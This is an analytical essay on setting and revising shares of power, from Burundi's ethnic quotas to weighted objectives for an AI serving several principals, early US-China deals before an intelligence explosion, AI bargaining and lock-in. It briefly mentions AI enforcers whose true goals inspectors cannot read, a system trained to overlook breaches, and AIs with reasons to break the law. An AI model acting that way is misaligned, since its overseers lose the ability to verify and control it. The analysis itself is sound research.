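Unlike a scheduled change, a scheduled review can leave the old rule in place if it produces no result. Burundi's ethnic quotas are an example. Hutus make up about 85% of the population and Tutsis about 14%. Raffoul and Ndayiragije (2023), in *The review of constitutionalized ethnic quotas in Burundi*, describe how the 2000 Arusha peace agreement and the 2005 constitution divided power after a long civil war. Hutus got 60% of government posts and National Assembly seats, and Tutsis got 40%. Three more Assembly seats went to the Twa, a much smaller group. The Senate, army and police were half Hutu and half Tutsi.

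These quotas were meant to be temporary. Article 289 of the 2018 constitution gave the Senate five years to assess them "in order to end or extend" the system. The Senate of Burundi quoted this wording when it opened the review on 31 July 2023. According to ConstitutionNet (2023), the Senate would hold meetings in every province and then send a report to the president, who would decide whether to keep the quotas.

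The people it consulted disagreed about what the quotas were for and therefore when they should end. Raffoul and Ndayiragije report that many in the ruling party, the CNDD-FDD, saw them as a barrier to appointing people on merit, or as a remedy for the past exclusion of Hutus that was no longer needed once representation was balanced. The opposition mostly saw them as a guarantee for Tutsis, who still had reason to be afraid. The newspaper Le Renouveau reported that most of the ministry officials at one meeting opposed abolishing the quotas. At the launch, some participants argued that the constitution could not be revised so close to the 2025 and 2027 elections.

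The review had not ended the quotas by July 2025, around the time the Senate's report was due. International IDEA's *Burundi* (2025) reports that the Senate elected that month still had one Hutu and one Tutsi from each of the five provinces, plus three Twa members.

Abolishing Burundi's quotas would require revising the constitution, so they continue if nobody acts. Under a dynamic provision, they would have lapsed unless politicians voted to renew them. Burundi's default is safer for weights that protect a minority, because the majority can't remove the protection simply by failing to act. Expiry by default makes more sense if the weights protect a privilege, but as the arguments in Burundi show, the parties may not agree on which kind they have.

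The surviving quotas protect much less than they appear to. Under the 2018 constitution, ordinary laws no longer need a qualified majority. If a law needs two thirds of the votes, 40% of the members can block it by voting together, but if it needs only half, they can't. The ruling party also filled Tutsi seats with its own members, gave most of the influential ministries to loyal Hutus and moved decisions to bodies outside the quota system. In the lower ranks, a commission of the Senate of Burundi found that none of the institutions it visited even met the constitution's rules on ethnic, regional and gender balance.

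Meanwhile, the party removed most of its competition. The government suspended the main opposition party in 2023 and later reinstated it without its longtime leader (*Bye-bye Arusha Accords as Burundi solidifies one-party rule*, Mail & Guardian, 2025). After the 2025 elections, the CNDD-FDD held 108 of the 111 seats in the National Assembly and the Twa held the other three (Nzopfabarushe and Ntakirutimana, *La consolidation de l'autoritarisme à l'épreuve de la fragilité macroéconomique persistante*, 2026). The quotas fixed each group's number of seats but did not ensure that the people holding them could act independently.

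### Who has to agree to a change

With one party holding almost every seat, a supermajority requirement protects nobody, because the party can reach two thirds or three quarters on its own. Raffoul and Ndayiragije point out that Tutsi members are unlikely to resist, because votes in parliament are not anonymous and members lose their seats if the party expels them. ConstitutionNet's *Requirements for Constitutional Amendments* notes that the same threshold can be a serious barrier in one country and a low one in another, depending on the political landscape.

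Supermajority rules can also fail by being too strict, like the IMF's 85% rule, which gives the United States a veto. If five parties with equal votes need 60% to revise their shares, three can take from the other two. If they need more than 80%, each party has a veto and the shares are almost frozen. At exactly 80%, it takes two parties to block a change. That compromise works only while the parties remain independent, because a party that gains control of three others can revise the shares without the fifth's consent.

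A rule can protect a party's share by requiring that party's consent to any reduction, as the US constitution does for each state's equal vote in the Senate. The protection then doesn't depend on how the other votes are distributed. But the party will often refuse, even when its share is badly out of date.

Parties can also set different requirements for changing different parts of an agreement. Dixon and Landau, in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, favour constitutions that make most provisions fairly easy to change but protect certain ones with stricter rules. A and B could let a joint commission move the division by up to 5 points from its starting value, and require both governments' consent for any larger change or for any change to the commission's powers. The limit has to apply to the total movement, because if it applied to each decision separately, four decisions could move the division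 from 50:50 to 70:30.

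## Fixed weights inside an AI's objective

States A and B wouldn't need a joint commission if they could settle everything in the AI's objective on the first day. In the simplest design, the AI picks the policy with the highest weighted total of the two states' scores. Suppose one policy scores 60 for A and 40 for B, and another scores 50 for both. If A's weight is 0.7 and B's is 0.3, the totals are 54 and 50, so the AI picks the policy that favours A. If the weights are swapped, the totals are 46 and 50, so it picks the policy that scores 50 for both.

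The scores are *utilities*, numbers that represent how much a principal wants each outcome. When a policy's result is uncertain, the AI uses *expected utility*, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For example, an even chance of 60 or 0 has an expected utility of 30.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that, under certain conditions, the utility of anyone who decides for a group must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The conditions are that the members and the decision-maker all maximise expected utility, and that the decision-maker follows any preference all the members share (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022, *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*). Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later writers have proved the theorem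 in several ways.

The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Under these conditions, every *Pareto-optimal* policy for a shared AI, meaning one that nobody can improve for one principal without making it worse for another, maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights.

A graph shows why. Each policy is a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. Because the AI can choose between policies at random before it starts, the points fill a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A straight line can be drawn through any point on the region's outer edge so that the whole region lies on one side, and the line's slope gives the weights.

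Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Critch points out that a machine that maximizes only one state's utility is also Pareto-optimal, though no two states would agree to build it. The theorem does support freezing the weights once states A and B have chosen them, provided they agree about how likely things are.

### Principals who expect different things

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell show what goes wrong when an AI's owners have different beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake they haven't seen yet. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

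If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the bet, but no robot with fixed weights will carry it out. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, the robot gives her everything whatever the colour. If her weight is below one third, it gives Bob everything. For weights in between, it always cuts the cake in half.

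The rule that such a robot needs follows from a short calculation. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the initial weights of states A and B, and let $P_A(x)$ and $P_B(x)$ be the probabilities that they give to the AI observing $x$. Before the AI starts, A and B want the policy that maximises

$$w_A\,E_A[U_A] + w_B\,E_B[U_B]$$

where each state works out its expected utility from its own beliefs. Splitting both expectations according to what the AI might observe gives

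$$\sum_x \Big( w_A P_A(x)\,E_A[U_A \mid x] + w_B P_B(x)\,E_B[U_B \mid x] \Big)$$

What the AI does after one observation has no effect on the terms for the others, so the best policy maximises each term in the sum separately. Once the AI has observed $x$, it should therefore multiply A's utility by $w_A P_A(x)$ and B's by $w_B P_B(x)$. Rescaled so that the two weights add up to 1, A's new weight is

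$$w_A' = \frac{w_A P_A(x)}{w_A P_A(x) + w_B P_B(x)}$$

Suppose the weights start equal, and the AI observes something to which A gave a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1. A second observation of the same kind would make them 0.94 and 0.06. In general, the AI multiplies each principal's initial weight by the probability that principal gave to everything the AI has observed so far, given what the AI did. If A and B have the same beliefs, the AI multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio stays the same, as in Harsanyi's case.

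Both states can welcome this rule beforehand. If A gives $x$ a probability of 0.8, it expects a weight of 0.8 with that probability and 0.2 otherwise, which averages 0.68. B, which gives $x$ a probability of 0.2, also expects 0.68. Each expects more than its original half, although the two weights can never add up to more than 1.

The AI doesn't turn every disagreement into a bet. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of the colour, each would expect 18 from betting and 20 from splitting the cake. The rule would move their weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still cut the cake in half.

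### After one side has lost

Once the AI has observed $x$, B has a weight of 0.2 and can no longer win the bet. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement works only if the principals are still willing to honour it then.

Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, studied how a principal's prospects change when the other principal's predictions prove more accurate. They simulated an agent on a grid with two goals, each wanted by only one principal. One principal believed that the agent's moves always worked, while the other believed that they failed a fifth of the time. The agent first headed for the goal of the principal who expected failures, but after eight successful moves in a row, it turned towards the other goal. If the two principals had started with equal weights, eight successes would have left the one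 who expected failures with a weight of about 0.14.

At each step, Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations to estimate what the losing principal still expected to get. The estimate stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. When moves could in fact fail, the first one did, and the principal who had thought failure impossible immediately lost all influence. No later success can restore it, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. Desai and colleagues note that a principal with such poor prospects may be tempted to stop cooperating.

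States A and B can each make 30 units alone, so either would leave if a lost bet gave it less than that. Without an outside enforcer, the AI can only settle bets that leave each state with between 30 and 70 of the 100 units. If neither state could stop the AI, it could enforce larger bets, but the loser could not leave even if the bet had been a mistake.

Small disagreements also add up. Suppose the AI observes one yes-or-no outcome a day, and A always gives "yes" a 55% chance while B gives it 45%. If A is right, its weight will typically reach 99% in about 230 days. If the true chance is 50%, A and B are equally wrong, but after 230 days there is still almost an even chance that luck alone has given one of them more than 90% of the weight. Markets have a similar problem. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models a market where traders die and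 new ones replace them. The richest traders in the model at any time are those whose bold bets happened to pay off, although economists have argued that traders with accurate beliefs should end up with most of the wealth.

### Why the moving weights don't track power

A and B agree on the initial weights and this updating rule on the first day, and neither can ask for more later, so updating the weights isn't renegotiation. The rule rewards correct predictions, which makes it quite different from one that follows power.

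Suppose A develops better chips and could now win a 70:30 division. If both states had thought this equally likely, their weights don't change and the mismatch remains. If B had given A's rise a probability of 0.8 and A had given it only 0.2, B's weight goes up to 0.8, so the now weaker state gets most of the influence. The rule can therefore increase the mismatch, and A may want to renegotiate more than it would under frozen weights.

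The bets also give both states new reasons to cheat. If A can influence what the AI observes, it gains by making its own predictions come true. A and B may also misstate their beliefs. A NIPS reviewer of Desai and colleagues' work (2018) thought that the rule discourages this, because a principal with an inaccurate model loses weight, but that isn't always enough. In the cake example, suppose that Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and that Alice thinks red has a 30% chance and Bob thinks 20%. If both are honest, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. If Alice claims 45%, a red cake raises her weight to 0.69 and she gets all of it, while a green one lowers her weight only to 0.41 and she still gets half. By her real beliefs, she now expects 23 instead of 20.

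Critch lists dishonest reports among the problems still to solve. *Diverse Beliefs* (2010) finds that in a simple market where traders can pretend to hold beliefs they don't, the resulting deal never makes all of them better off and can make all of them worse off.

Even if A and B are honest, they may disagree only because one has seen evidence the other hasn't. Critch's result assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Otherwise, A would do better to learn what B knows than to bet against B, and Critch suggests that A might give up some of its weight in return for the information. Agreeing to trust the AI's own forecasts wouldn't fully solve the problem, because A and B could still disagree about what those forecasts will be.

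### Whether an AI should settle bets at all

Alice and Bob both like their bet, but it gives them less in total. Whatever the colour, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas they would get 40 between them if the robot cut the cake in half. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he argues that a shared preference shouldn't bind a decision-maker when people hold it for conflicting reasons.

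*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) turns this objection into a test. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. The cake bet fails because Alice gains only if red has more than a two-thirds chance and Bob gains only if green does. Sharing a risk can pass the test even when beliefs differ. In one of the paper's examples, a company's founder thinks it has a 90% chance of success and an investor thinks it has a 30% chance. The investor pays the initial $1 million in return for half of the profit. Both would still want this deal if they shared the founder's belief.

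If A and B reject bets, they can keep fixed weights and give the AI a single set of beliefs. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) asks how a group can do this and still choose and learn as consistently as a rational person. When there are at least three possible states of the world, only one family of methods achieves this while minimally respecting unanimous preferences and avoiding sudden jumps when opinions change slightly. The group adds utilities with fixed weights but multiplies probabilities.

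With two equally trusted principals, this means multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root, and rescaling so the results sum to 1. If A gives $x$ a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.2, the result is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$. The alternative to $x$ also gets 0.4, so after rescaling the AI treats each as 50% likely. With these beliefs and equal weights, the AI would split the cake in half.

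Taking an ordinary average of the probabilities makes the group inconsistent, although it seems more natural. In Dietrich's example, two gentlemen are considering a duel, and then learn that one of them doesn't have a better weapon after all. The group gives the other man an 83% chance of being the stronger if it averages their opinions and then accounts for the news, but a 72% chance if each man accounts for the news before the group averages.

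An AI with a single set of beliefs will sometimes override a preference that all its principals share, as when it refuses Alice and Bob their bet. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that a planner who always follows unanimous preferences has to give at least one person a weight of zero, unless the predictions that each person finds most plausible overlap. Critch's machine avoids this only because it evaluates each principal's utility using that principal's own beliefs.

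Pivato, in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, proposes requiring the planner to follow only those shared preferences that stay stable in the long run as people learn more. This weaker requirement still implies that the planner must add up utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but the planner no longer has to honour agreements that last only until the evidence comes in.

Refusing bets can also be a mistake. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) considers two people whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what they consume. They bet on an event that one thinks has a 60% chance and the other a 40% chance. An even split would be better for both only if the true chance were between about 45% and 55%. Outside that range, the one whose estimate is closer to the truth is better off with the bet, but nobody knows in advance which one that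 is.

Pooling beliefs still looks safer than betting for A and B, since either can walk away after losing a bet. The argument for betting is that it makes a shared AI more attractive at the start, when two states that disagree might otherwise build separate ones. But another NIPS reviewer doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, because they often prefer a fairer deal even if it forgoes some gains.

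### Equal weights and equal resources

Even if A and B agree about every probability, they still have to decide what equal weights mean. *Measure of Morality* (2025) explains that a person's choices fix their utilities only up to the unit and the zero point, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If Bob triples his numbers, reporting that a whole cake is worth 90 to him and half is worth 60, he would still make the same choices. But with equal weights, giving him the whole cake now scores 90 and halving it scores 80, so the robot gives him all of it.

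A common remedy is to rescale each principal's utilities so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) derives a rule of this type from a set of basic conditions, though it averages beliefs in the ordinary way. Rescaling removes the advantage Bob gets from tripling his numbers, but the result depends on which outcomes the scale includes. Suppose the scale includes a war that would destroy B but hardly affect A. B might then score destruction at 0, peace with no resources at 0.9, and peace with all 100 units at 1. The resources are worth only 0.1 to B, but they might be worth nearly 1 to A. If each side values every extra unit as much as the last, the AI will give everything to A because B has more to lose from war.

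Nash's rule avoids this problem, because tripling Bob's numbers triples every product of gains, so the same outcome still has the highest product. A and B could use Nash's rule to choose a division and then look for weights that produce it. However, Critch notes that weights can't always pick out a single outcome. If each state's utility is proportional to the resources it gets, and both use the same scale, equal weights give every division the same total.

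Even on a common scale, the same weights can produce very different shares, depending on how quickly each state's satisfaction levels off. In the table, A and B have the same tastes and divide a fixed total.

| Satisfaction rises with | Shares at weights of 50:50 | Shares at weights of 60:40 | Shares at weights of 80:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount | Any division | 100:0 | 100:0 |
| Its square root | 50:50 | 69:31 | 94:6 |
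| Its logarithm | 50:50 | 60:40 | 80:20 |

The shares match the weights only if satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the amount. If it rises in proportion to the amount, A gets everything even if its weight is only slightly larger than B's. A and B may therefore think 60:40 weights are a modest compromise when they actually give everything to A.

Differences in taste matter just as much. Suppose A always wants more, so its satisfaction rises steadily from 0 with no resources to 1 with all 100 units, while B needs only 10 units to be completely satisfied. Each of the first 10 units adds 0.1 to B's satisfaction but only 0.01 to A's. With equal weights, the AI therefore gives B 10 units and A the other 90.

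| Method | A's units | B's units | A's satisfaction | B's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 90 | 10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Equal resources | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 |

B is satisfied with its 10 units, and total satisfaction is higher with equal weights. But if B had received 50 units, it could have sold 40 to A or saved them in case its needs grew. An objective that records only B's wishes on the first day would keep giving it 10 units even if it later needed 60.

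An AI that kept asking B what it wanted would have the opposite problem. If B said it needed 60 units, each one would add 1/60 to the score, more than the 1/100 added by a unit given to A, so the AI would give B all 60. B could get 99 units by claiming to need 99. A party with modest wishes receives little if it is honest, so it has a strong reason to exaggerate.

Dividing the resources directly avoids these problems. Neither state has to reveal its wishes or compare them with the other's, and each can check that it has received 50 units. They can still trade afterwards, so A can buy what B doesn't need. They can also bet with each other and decide for themselves how much to risk.

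However, A and B can't divide everything that a shared AI decides. The AI has to follow one set of safety rules, for example, and if it manages a river that crosses both countries, it has to choose one level for the dam. Decisions like these still need weights or votes, but the states could use the weights only for these decisions and divide money, computing power and other countable resources separately.

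## Agreeing on shares before advanced AI settles the balance of power

If A and B divide their countable resources directly, they still have to decide when to do it. In Forethought's 2026 paper on early agreements, Fin Moorhouse argues for doing so before an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that one power could overtake all the others. Moorhouse imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to take all future resources. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1.

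Moorhouse assumes that each power's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what it gets, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On a base-10 scale, 10,000 units score 4 and 1 unit scores 0. The gamble, an even chance of either, has an expected score of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each power 5,000 units, fifty times what the gamble is worth to it.

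If A's chance of winning is $p$, A should accept any guaranteed amount above $10^{4p}$, and B any amount above $10^{4(1-p)}$. The surplus is the 10,000 units minus both minimums.

| A's chance of winning | A's minimum | B's minimum | Surplus | A's share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 50% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 88% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 94% |
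| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 98% |

Both powers prefer an even split to the gamble as long as A's chance of winning is between about 7.5% and 92.5%. Moorhouse adds that some deal is always possible unless one side is certain to win. This is very slightly wrong, because the smallest shares the two sides would accept add up to more than 10,000 once the weaker side's chance falls below about one in 92,000.

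The last column applies Nash's rule to Moorhouse's figures. With a 90% chance of winning, A would still rather have half than gamble, but it could expect to get about 88% by bargaining. An even split can therefore remain acceptable to A long after A no longer has a reason to offer it.

### What the result depends on

This result depends mostly on the assumption that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the units a power holds. If satisfaction rose with the square root instead, the gamble would be worth about 2,550 units at even odds, and both powers would accept half only if each had between about a 30% and 70% chance of winning. If every unit counted the same, neither power would gain from a deal. The logarithm probably fits a government that mainly wants its people to be safe and rich fairly well. A government that wants to spread its ideology as widely as possible may come closer to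 valuing every unit equally.

Disagreement about the odds matters less. Moorhouse assumes that the powers agree on them, but an even split would satisfy both powers even if each were 90% sure of winning, because each would then want at least 3,981 units, which is less than half. An even split fails only when one of them is more than 92.5% sure.

### Why waiting is risky

Moorhouse's second argument in the Forethought paper is that the surplus tends to shrink. Nobody can predict which way the odds will move, since a predictable change would already be part of today's odds. But a move away from 50% reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards 50% increases it. If the odds are even today and will be either 90:10 or 10:90 next year, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 in both cases.

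The surplus shrinks if the powers wait because they lose protection against their odds getting worse, though they could still share all 10,000 units next year.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 90% now and will be either 99% or 81% next year, and that the two sides split the surplus equally in any deal. Today A would get 6,989 units and B 3,011. If they wait, A gets either 9,560 or 5,866. A values that gamble at about 7,490 guaranteed units, so it would rather wait. B values waiting at only about 1,350. Both would therefore prefer an 80:20 deal today to waiting. This example fits Moorhouse's general claim that the weaker side can always offer enough to make an early deal worthwhile, but B has to accept much less than half.

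Early deals can also make shares depend on what people learn later. In one of Moorhouse's examples, Ava and Ben hold 50 units each and agree that a certain moral theory has a 10% chance of being correct. Ava thinks each unit can do 100 times as much good if the theory is correct, while Ben values units the same either way. They agree that Ben will give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, and that otherwise Ava will give Ben 6 of hers. Ava's expected good rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units.

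Unlike Alice and Bob's cake bet, this deal doesn't depend on different beliefs, so it would pass the no-betting test of Gilboa and colleagues. But somebody has to rule on whether the theory is correct, and Moorhouse suggests an AI that both parties choose in advance.

### Holding the stronger side to the deal

In the two-state example, A keeps an agreement only if conflict would leave it with less in later years. A power with a decisive advantage could permanently take all 10,000 units, twice its share under an even split, so no amount of patience would make it keep the agreement. Enforcement therefore has to stop either power from gaining such an advantage.

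Under one proposal in the Forethought paper, the two powers grow in step and respond to small breaches before they add up. This works only if each can see the other's strength and no single breach is decisive. Arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and inspections, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Satellites can find missile silos but can't detect a better algorithm, so B could count A's chips and still miss a doubling in what A gets from them. Moorhouse admits that a power might build the key technology in secret.

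The powers could also bind themselves with AI systems. Each could hand control of retaliation to an AI that would strike back even when doing so no longer made sense, and install another system that would damage its own side if that side broke the terms. Such systems would make threats and promises credible, as the bet did for Schelling's house buyer, but only if B knows what A's system will really do. A could have trained it to overlook one kind of breach. A system that retaliates when retaliation is pointless may also retaliate after a false alarm.

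According to *Law-Following AI 3*, AIs that simply pursue what their principals want will have reasons to break the law. This makes it harder for two nations to promise, before they have advanced AI, to split the gains from it.

Finally, the powers could jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to stop either of them. In the past, each side would have tried to capture such an enforcer before anything else. Moorhouse thinks an AI enforcer could avoid this if both powers can check its goals and neither can tamper with them. Inspecting one jointly built system should be easier than inspecting a rival's secret ones. But nobody can yet reliably read a large model's goals from its *weights*, the numbers set during training. If the inspectors misjudged its goals, the powers would have built a force that neither could stop.

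Moorhouse is more hopeful than not that some mixture of these methods could work, but suspects that leaders may find them too strange to trust. Some commenters on Moorhouse's summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, wanted a different agreement. One proposed that the United States and China build a single AI that pursues "the good", which would remove the need to police two sets of resources. Another preferred that they agree not to build superintelligent AI until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe.

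### A deal in stages

A more modest agreement would cover only the resources the powers can use in the next 20 years or so, and they would renegotiate towards the end of that period. The Forethought paper cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a precedent, which provided for a review after 30 years. The signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth to them, and Moorhouse thinks the review may have made the treaty possible.

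Moorhouse has two doubts about staged deals. By the time the sides renegotiate, one may be much stronger, and the new terms will favor it. Both sides will also know when the deal expires, so they may race to strengthen their positions before then and cause the deal to collapse early.

The first doubt is less serious than it looks, because a staged deal would still be worth much more than no deal. Suppose the odds are even today and will be either 90:10 or 10:90 when the powers renegotiate. Nash's rule would then give the stronger side about 8,850 units and the weaker about 1,150. For a power that doesn't know which side it will be on, the staged deal is worth about 3,200 guaranteed units today. That is less than the 5,000 from a lasting even split, but 32 times the value of no deal. Even if the odds went to 99:1, the staged deal would be worth about 1,230.

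These figures assume that the powers reach a second agreement, but a race could prevent one. A power that gains a decisive advantage the year before the talks would have no reason to attend them.

### When the AIs do the bargaining

Without an early deal, the powers may leave the division to their AI systems. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) divides such a negotiation into two phases. In the first, each AI decides what to commit itself to, how much to learn about the other's commitments, and whether to prepare further before committing. It ends up with a *program*, a procedure for choosing its demands and its response if talks fail. The second phase begins when each AI knows the other's program, and the two programs then determine the outcome.

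One AI's program can depend on the other's. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI demands everything if it can prove that its opponent would give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. AIs may therefore be able to make subtler commitments than "cross my heart", but these can still clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group that published DiGiovanni's model, describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60%, not yet knowing that the other has done the same. Schelling's negotiators who sign binding letters before the post arrives have the same problem.

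Most models of bargaining assume an equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is a best reply to the other's. DiGiovanni's model drops this assumption, so even very capable AIs may make incompatible demands in it. The model covers only two parties with fully credible commitments and no private information, and these conditions probably make agreement easier than it would be in reality.

Two AIs that both treated 50:50 as the obvious division would avoid the clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that advanced AIs will necessarily agree on what is fair, and is studying *safe Pareto improvements* instead. These change how the parties bargain so that each is better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AIs could agree that if their demands clash, they will simulate a war and honour the result. If each side has an even chance of winning all 100 units at stake but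 would lose 20 units by fighting a real war, each expects 30 units from the real war and 50 from the simulation.

Both sides may demand more if conflict would do less harm. The Center suggests that an AI would join such a scheme only if its opponent's demands would be the same whether or not it joined. If the scheme works, it reduces the harm from a breakdown without fixing anybody's share. The Center also warns that AIs or their developers could rule out the scheme by hastily making crude commitments. A frozen share that two governments agreed on in a hurry could be one such commitment.

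### Counting everyone now alive

An even split between the United States and China would give the future's resources to two countries with about a fifth of the world's people. In the Forethought paper, Moorhouse prefers this to one country taking everything, because two systems leave room for comparison, competition and trade between different moral views. Moorhouse also compares early deals to choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance", where people don't know which position in society they will occupy. But American and Chinese leaders know much more than that about their position, since they are unsure which of the two powers will win but already know that they don't govern a country such as Nigeria or Brazil.

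*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is a much older proposal that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would then act where those wishes agree. The process starts from everyone now alive and gives nobody extra weight for having built the AI.

Yudkowsky's first reason for equal weights is that the programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. The second is that unequal weights would give others a reason to fight over the starting point. Someone called Dennis might say that fairness requires him to own the world. But no one else would recommend giving in to such claims if they had to suggest a general policy to the programmers without naming themselves.

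Yudkowsky's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds a focal-point argument. Before the AI has worked anything out, Alice can't give Carol a good reason to prefer Alice's wishes to Bob's, so the obvious process for them all to agree on is one that counts everyone. Moorhouse's argument for early deals also relies on ignorance, but it covers two parties rather than billions.

The boundary around "everyone now alive" needs more defending. Yudkowsky leaves out animals and the dead partly because they can't object or withdraw their support, and partly because the living can still choose to include them. Babies and uncontacted tribes can't object either, but Yudkowsky includes them because their relatives might take offence, because ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead, and because it keeps the boundary simple. So the boundary depends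 to some extent on who could cause trouble, as it did when the mackerel states finally included Iceland.

Animals could still do well if some people care strongly about them, because the process isn't a majority vote. In the 2004 paper, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

Equal weights can go badly wrong if the fallback is a bad one. In one version, delegates for different people bargain, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person decides everything. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, the fallback is worth

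$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

That is worse than getting nothing, so everyone else would give the 1% all the resources in return for a promise to do no harm. Yudkowsky credits this objection to Thomas Cederborg and accepts that it rules out the random fallback. The result here depends on what a hostile minority could do to everyone else, rather than on what each party could get alone, as in A and B's bargain.

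Yudkowsky also worries about a selfish majority, and considers letting the people who contributed to the project veto the result, but not rewrite it. The veto would give them more power than anyone else, even though everyone's wishes started with equal weight. Yudkowsky now thinks the scheme is much too difficult for a first advanced AI.

The scheme fixes much less in advance than an equal division of resources would. Yudkowsky wanted the process to be able to rewrite or replace itself if people, on reflection, would want that. For the same reason, he argued in the 2004 paper against starting with a separate AI wish for each person. A collective process could later give each person a separate share, but people who started with separate shares would have no joint process for changing the arrangement. Any mistake the programmers made in dividing things up would therefore be permanent.

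### Deciding too early

Every early deal relies on what people understand now. In the Forethought paper, Moorhouse separates two kinds of regret. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has lost money but made no mistake. Someone else may later realise that a deal was foolish even given what they knew when they signed it. The second kind is more worrying, especially if people can no longer work to earn back what they lost.

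In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens equal vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold the vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. An equal division therefore doesn't stay equal if people can sell their shares before they understand them.

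Moorhouse suggests some safeguards, such as testing whether people understand a deal or letting them commit no more than perhaps 10% of their claim on future resources. A court or a later AI could also cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. But allowing this makes the shares less secure. If A could cancel an even split by persuading a future AI that the deal had been unwise, B would have to defend its half again.

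MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, with one hard-to-reverse decision after another. In the earlier model of random drift, states whose power drifts by 2 points in a typical year should renegotiate about every 22 years. If a century of drift happened in 5 years, they should renegotiate every 5 years. Rapid change therefore favours short agreements, but an expiry date would also be most likely to start a race during such a period.

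In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, MacAskill recommends short terms for new institutions and proposes that major ones lapse unless their members reauthorise them. The international satellite organisation Intelsat began in this way, under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating definitive terms after five years, and these took effect four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

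### Agreements that don't wear out

Constitutions and treaties have so far depended on people who forget, change their minds and die. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could remove this limit, an argument MacAskill sets out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power could train an AI to understand and uphold a constitution, then give it control over the police and the armed forces. It could keep copies of the AI in many places so that no accident destroys them all. As later versions learned new things, the original could check whether they still had the same goals, much as if people could ask the framers of the US constitution what they meant instead of leaving it to judges.

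Two countries could make a treaty last in the same way. Each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, so they would face the inspection problem again. MacAskill expects both sides to want some treaties of this kind, though not necessarily permanent ones, because they would avoid the waste of war and economic conflict.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define *lock-in* as a point after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, though some things can still change. Holden Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called this claim a weak point of the argument because no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later provided one, but nobody can test a claim about such long periods.

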